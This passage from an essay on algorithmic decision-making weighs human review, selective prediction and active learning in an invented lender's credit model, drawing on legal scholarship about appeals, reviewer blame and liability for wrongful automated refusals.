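Whether he is right depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose reviewers of the invented lender's 300 appeals reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals and 8% of the correct ones. If 25 of the 300 people were wrongly refused, as in the earlier example, reviewers correct 20 errors and introduce 22 new ones. If wrongly refused people are more likely to appeal and make up 75 of the 300, reviewers correct 60 errors and introduce 18.

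Counting errors this way gives a loan to someone who defaults the same weight as a wrongful refusal. It might be fair for a lender that chose the system to bear more of the harm from the system's mistakes than an applicant who did not. The balance is harder to strike in welfare because, as Huq says, money paid to an ineligible person could have gone to someone in need.

Huq would prefer to improve the model, because he argues that correcting cases one at a time, which he calls "retail" review, can keep a bad system going and delay its repair. But he accepts that individual review can help diagnose a faulty system, and an appeal can reveal a false record that nobody else knows about. Better training data might reduce such mistakes, but it would not correct the record of the person who appeals.

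Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Besides being calibrated in the statistical sense, the model would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (undated) summarises his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

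In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that flaws in human judgement don't justify leaving decisions to machines. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, since he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. They therefore disagree partly about which decisions have one. Predicting whether a loan applicant will repay may have no ethical component, but deciding whether someone who missed payments after a bereavement deserves another chance probably does. A lender's refusal can involve both.

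Dignity does not clearly favour a human decider either. Huq suggests that people claiming welfare, who often face stigma, might find it less humiliating to deal with software than with an official who judges them. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers motivations ranging from accuracy to dignity for Europe's version of the right, and concludes that the right has fulfilled none of them. He wants legal mechanisms that foster human agency, and thinks that focusing on humans in the loop is no longer enough to do this.

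A right can gain acceptance without a theory that satisfies Huq. Shany (2023) examines how advocates have justified new human rights, and finds that they have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Public unease about automated refusals might be enough to create that political support.

### Blame without control

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Yet the policies let agencies justify adopting an algorithm by saying that a person will check it. Green argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

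Green's examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. Blaming the officers for a poor investigation draws attention away from the people who decided to use the software.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. Fink similarly uses "liability sponge" for a reviewer who is held responsible for failures they could not prevent.

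AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft unemployment rulings from hearing transcripts and documents, with the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it. If the referee disagrees and revises it, the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy. Some of the time saved is writing time, but five minutes is very little for checking a contested case. Because agreeing triggers no investigation, a referee with a long list of cases has an obvious reason to sign, and the claimant then receives a decision in the referee's name.

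The best reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors. Experienced staff in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores, although many participants in experiments did much worse. But only an organisation that has measured its own reviewers can make this reply, and Green's proposal would require that kind of evidence. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

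Institutional oversight, as Green calls it, places responsibility on the people who choose the system, who can pay for more reviewers or refuse to buy the system at all. Its weakness is that approval comes before the system is used. A legislature approving a welfare model cannot hear from people who are later wrongly denied benefits, so the agency would still need an appeals process.

### What the reviewer is there to do

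Crootof and colleagues accept that organisations often use reviewers badly, but they argue neither for nor against keeping a person in the loop. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a flexible person to inflexible software and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get a slow system in which the person's biases make the software less consistent and the software's speed leaves the person no time to think.

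"Humans in the Loop" recommends deciding what the person is for and lists nine possible roles. The person might correct errors, keep the system safe in an emergency, provide reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or take responsibility. The person might also stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a human job or help users deal with the system.

These roles need different working conditions. A loan officer who corrects errors needs the original documents and perhaps should not see the model's answer. An officer who explains refusals needs to see how the model reached its answer, and one who slows the process down needs permission to miss targets. A lender that provides none of these and still expects the officer to take responsibility has created a moral crumple zone.

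Defining a reviewer's role makes it easier to see when the reviewer lacks the means to perform it, but does not prevent this. A lender could write "corrects errors" in a job description and still allow only two minutes per file. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to address the whole system of people, software and organisation, and they draw lessons from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Their approach fits well with Green's proposal that agencies show their oversight works, because an agency can hardly do so before it has said what the overseer should achieve.

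### A threshold that someone has to defend

With selective prediction, responsibility can rest on a choice made in advance. Someone sets the threshold, knows roughly how many errors to expect and can record why the organisation accepted that number. An auditor can then check the record against later results. It is fair to ask the person who set the threshold to defend it because they had control over it, unlike a reviewer who inherits someone else's system.

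The hypothetical lender would have to record that it expects 400 errors on 9,000 accepted cases, including 250 wrongful refusals. It would also have to show how it weighed these errors, and whether it counted the harm to applicants as well as its own losses. An auditor could then see which harms the lender left out. By contrast, a loan officer who approves a wrongful refusal leaves no record of how many errors the lender was prepared to tolerate.

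In selective prediction, the person responsible for the confidence threshold can defend the policy of skipping human review above it, but not each decision the model makes. If a refused applicant asks why nobody read her file, that person can truthfully say that the model was 96% confident. This is not a reason to refuse her, and it will not satisfy her if the model was wrong.

Offering appeals only to people near the threshold would not solve this. Huq considers such a rule as a way to save reviewers' time, but rejects it because he doubts that reviewers would correct enough errors. The rule might also exclude people in Taylor's position altogether, because a false record can lead a model to make a very confident prediction.

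Applicants whom the model defers complain instead about the wait. Suppose that 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and that the model defers 370 of them and 630 of the other 9,000. The self-employed are 10% of applicants but 37% of those who wait. If a review takes five days, the average delay is 1.85 days for a self-employed applicant and 0.35 days for everyone else. Someone who needs a van to start work on Monday may prefer an instant answer to a slightly more accurate one.

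In other settings, people want human review and cannot get it. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated treatment. The case studies include content moderation, where a select few receive human review. A lender could do something similar by quietly sending its wealthiest customers' applications to reviewers. An auditor could not tell from deferral rates alone whether a group was being burdened or favoured, and would need to compare delays, refusals and errors for each group.

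### Corrections that reach later applicants

The accountability argument for active learning is that it can keep a system from repeating its mistakes. A reviewer who reverses a refusal helps one applicant, while an expert who labels the same case for training may improve the decisions on everyone like that applicant. If an organisation's main duty after a mistake is to stop repeating it, experts do more good by labelling cases for training than by reviewing decisions. Huq similarly prefers repairing the model to reviewing decisions one at a time.

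A wrong label can affect many of a model's later decisions, and it is hard to say whose fault the result is. Suppose five annotators each supply 200 labels, a software company trains a model on them, and a lender uses the model to decide on loan applications. No annotator decided to refuse anyone. The company could retrain the model without one annotator's labels and see whether a particular refusal changes. A change would show that the labels mattered, but not that the annotator was careless, since the company chose which cases to ask about and how to train on the answers.

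*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) traces the philosophical idea of a "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Matthias. It describes "meaningful human control" as an attempt to bridge the gap by working out how much influence and awareness a person needs. By that standard, an annotator is a poor choice of person to hold responsible, because they may know nothing about the applicants the model later refuses.

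The EU's AI Act can also place separate duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it and the organisation that deploys the system (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the paper that explains this, concludes that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The lender's credit model is not an agent, but it would raise a similar problem if nobody recorded which labels each version was trained on.

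Even when the work is divided, the lender can take responsibility to the applicant for every refusal and settle with its suppliers afterwards, just as a shop refunds a customer for a faulty kettle. The harder objection is that an applicant refused today gains nothing from a better model next year. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept in *Humanwashing* that learning from human feedback is a loop, but stress that its purpose is not oversight. They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the person acts during training or during the decision. A lender that answered a complaint about a refusal by describing its expert annotators would be humanwashing in their sense.

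### One wrongful refusal

Suppose a loan applicant delivers meals through an app. She took two weeks off, and the model mistook the gap in her income for a lost job and refused her with 96% confidence, although her bank statements show steady earnings over the year. The lender will never learn whether she would have repaid, so her complaint has to be about the mistaken inference rather than the outcome. She borrows elsewhere and pays £400 more in interest.

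| | Permanent human review | Selective prediction (accepted case) | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal | The officer who signed it, with developers' help on the score | Developers, and the threshold's owner for why nobody read the file | Developers, using the training records |
| Reverse it | The officer or a manager | A reviewer, if the lender hears appeals | Nobody, unless the lender adds appeals |
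| Compensate her | The lender | The lender | The lender, perhaps recovering the money from a supplier |
| Prevent a repetition | A manager, by instructing all the officers | The threshold's owner, by deferring similar cases | Developers, in the next approved model |

Permanent human review gives a refused loan applicant the clearest person to approach. If the officer read the bank statements and misjudged them, the officer can say so and reverse the refusal that day. If the officer just followed the score, the developers have to explain the refusal, as they would under the other designs. In that case, the lender should check how much time officers have per file before disciplining this one.

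Under selective prediction, the applicant is worse off on the first day because she has to find out that she can appeal. But the lender can protect the next applicant by sending every application with delivery-app income to reviewers from the following morning. If such applicants make up 200 of every 10,000, this adds at most 200 files to the 1,000 that reviewers already handle.

If a model is confident but wrong about an applicant, active learning alone could take months to help her or anyone else. An uncertainty-based query rule would probably not select her case, because the model was confident. If someone labels it after she complains, one corrected answer among thousands may not change the model's decision, even about her. Developers would probably need to find and label a few hundred similar files, then wait for the new model to pass its tests. After that, the correction would apply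 to every similar applicant without using any more of the reviewers' time.

She does not receive the £400 under any of the designs. The lender is the obvious party to pay her, since it chose the system and decided how much review to buy, but whether she can make it pay depends on the law where she lives. *Humans Outside the Loop* (undated) argues that existing liability rules, including contracts that limit liability, distance AI companies from the harm their products cause and make injured people less likely to recover anything. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Wilson and colleagues say the proposal would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to claim that a human played a role in theirs.

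The remedy for a wrong decision depends on what caused it. If a loan applicant is refused because her file contains someone else's default, neither a new threshold nor a few hundred more labels will fix the error. Someone has to correct the record, and the applicant is probably the only person who knows it is wrong.
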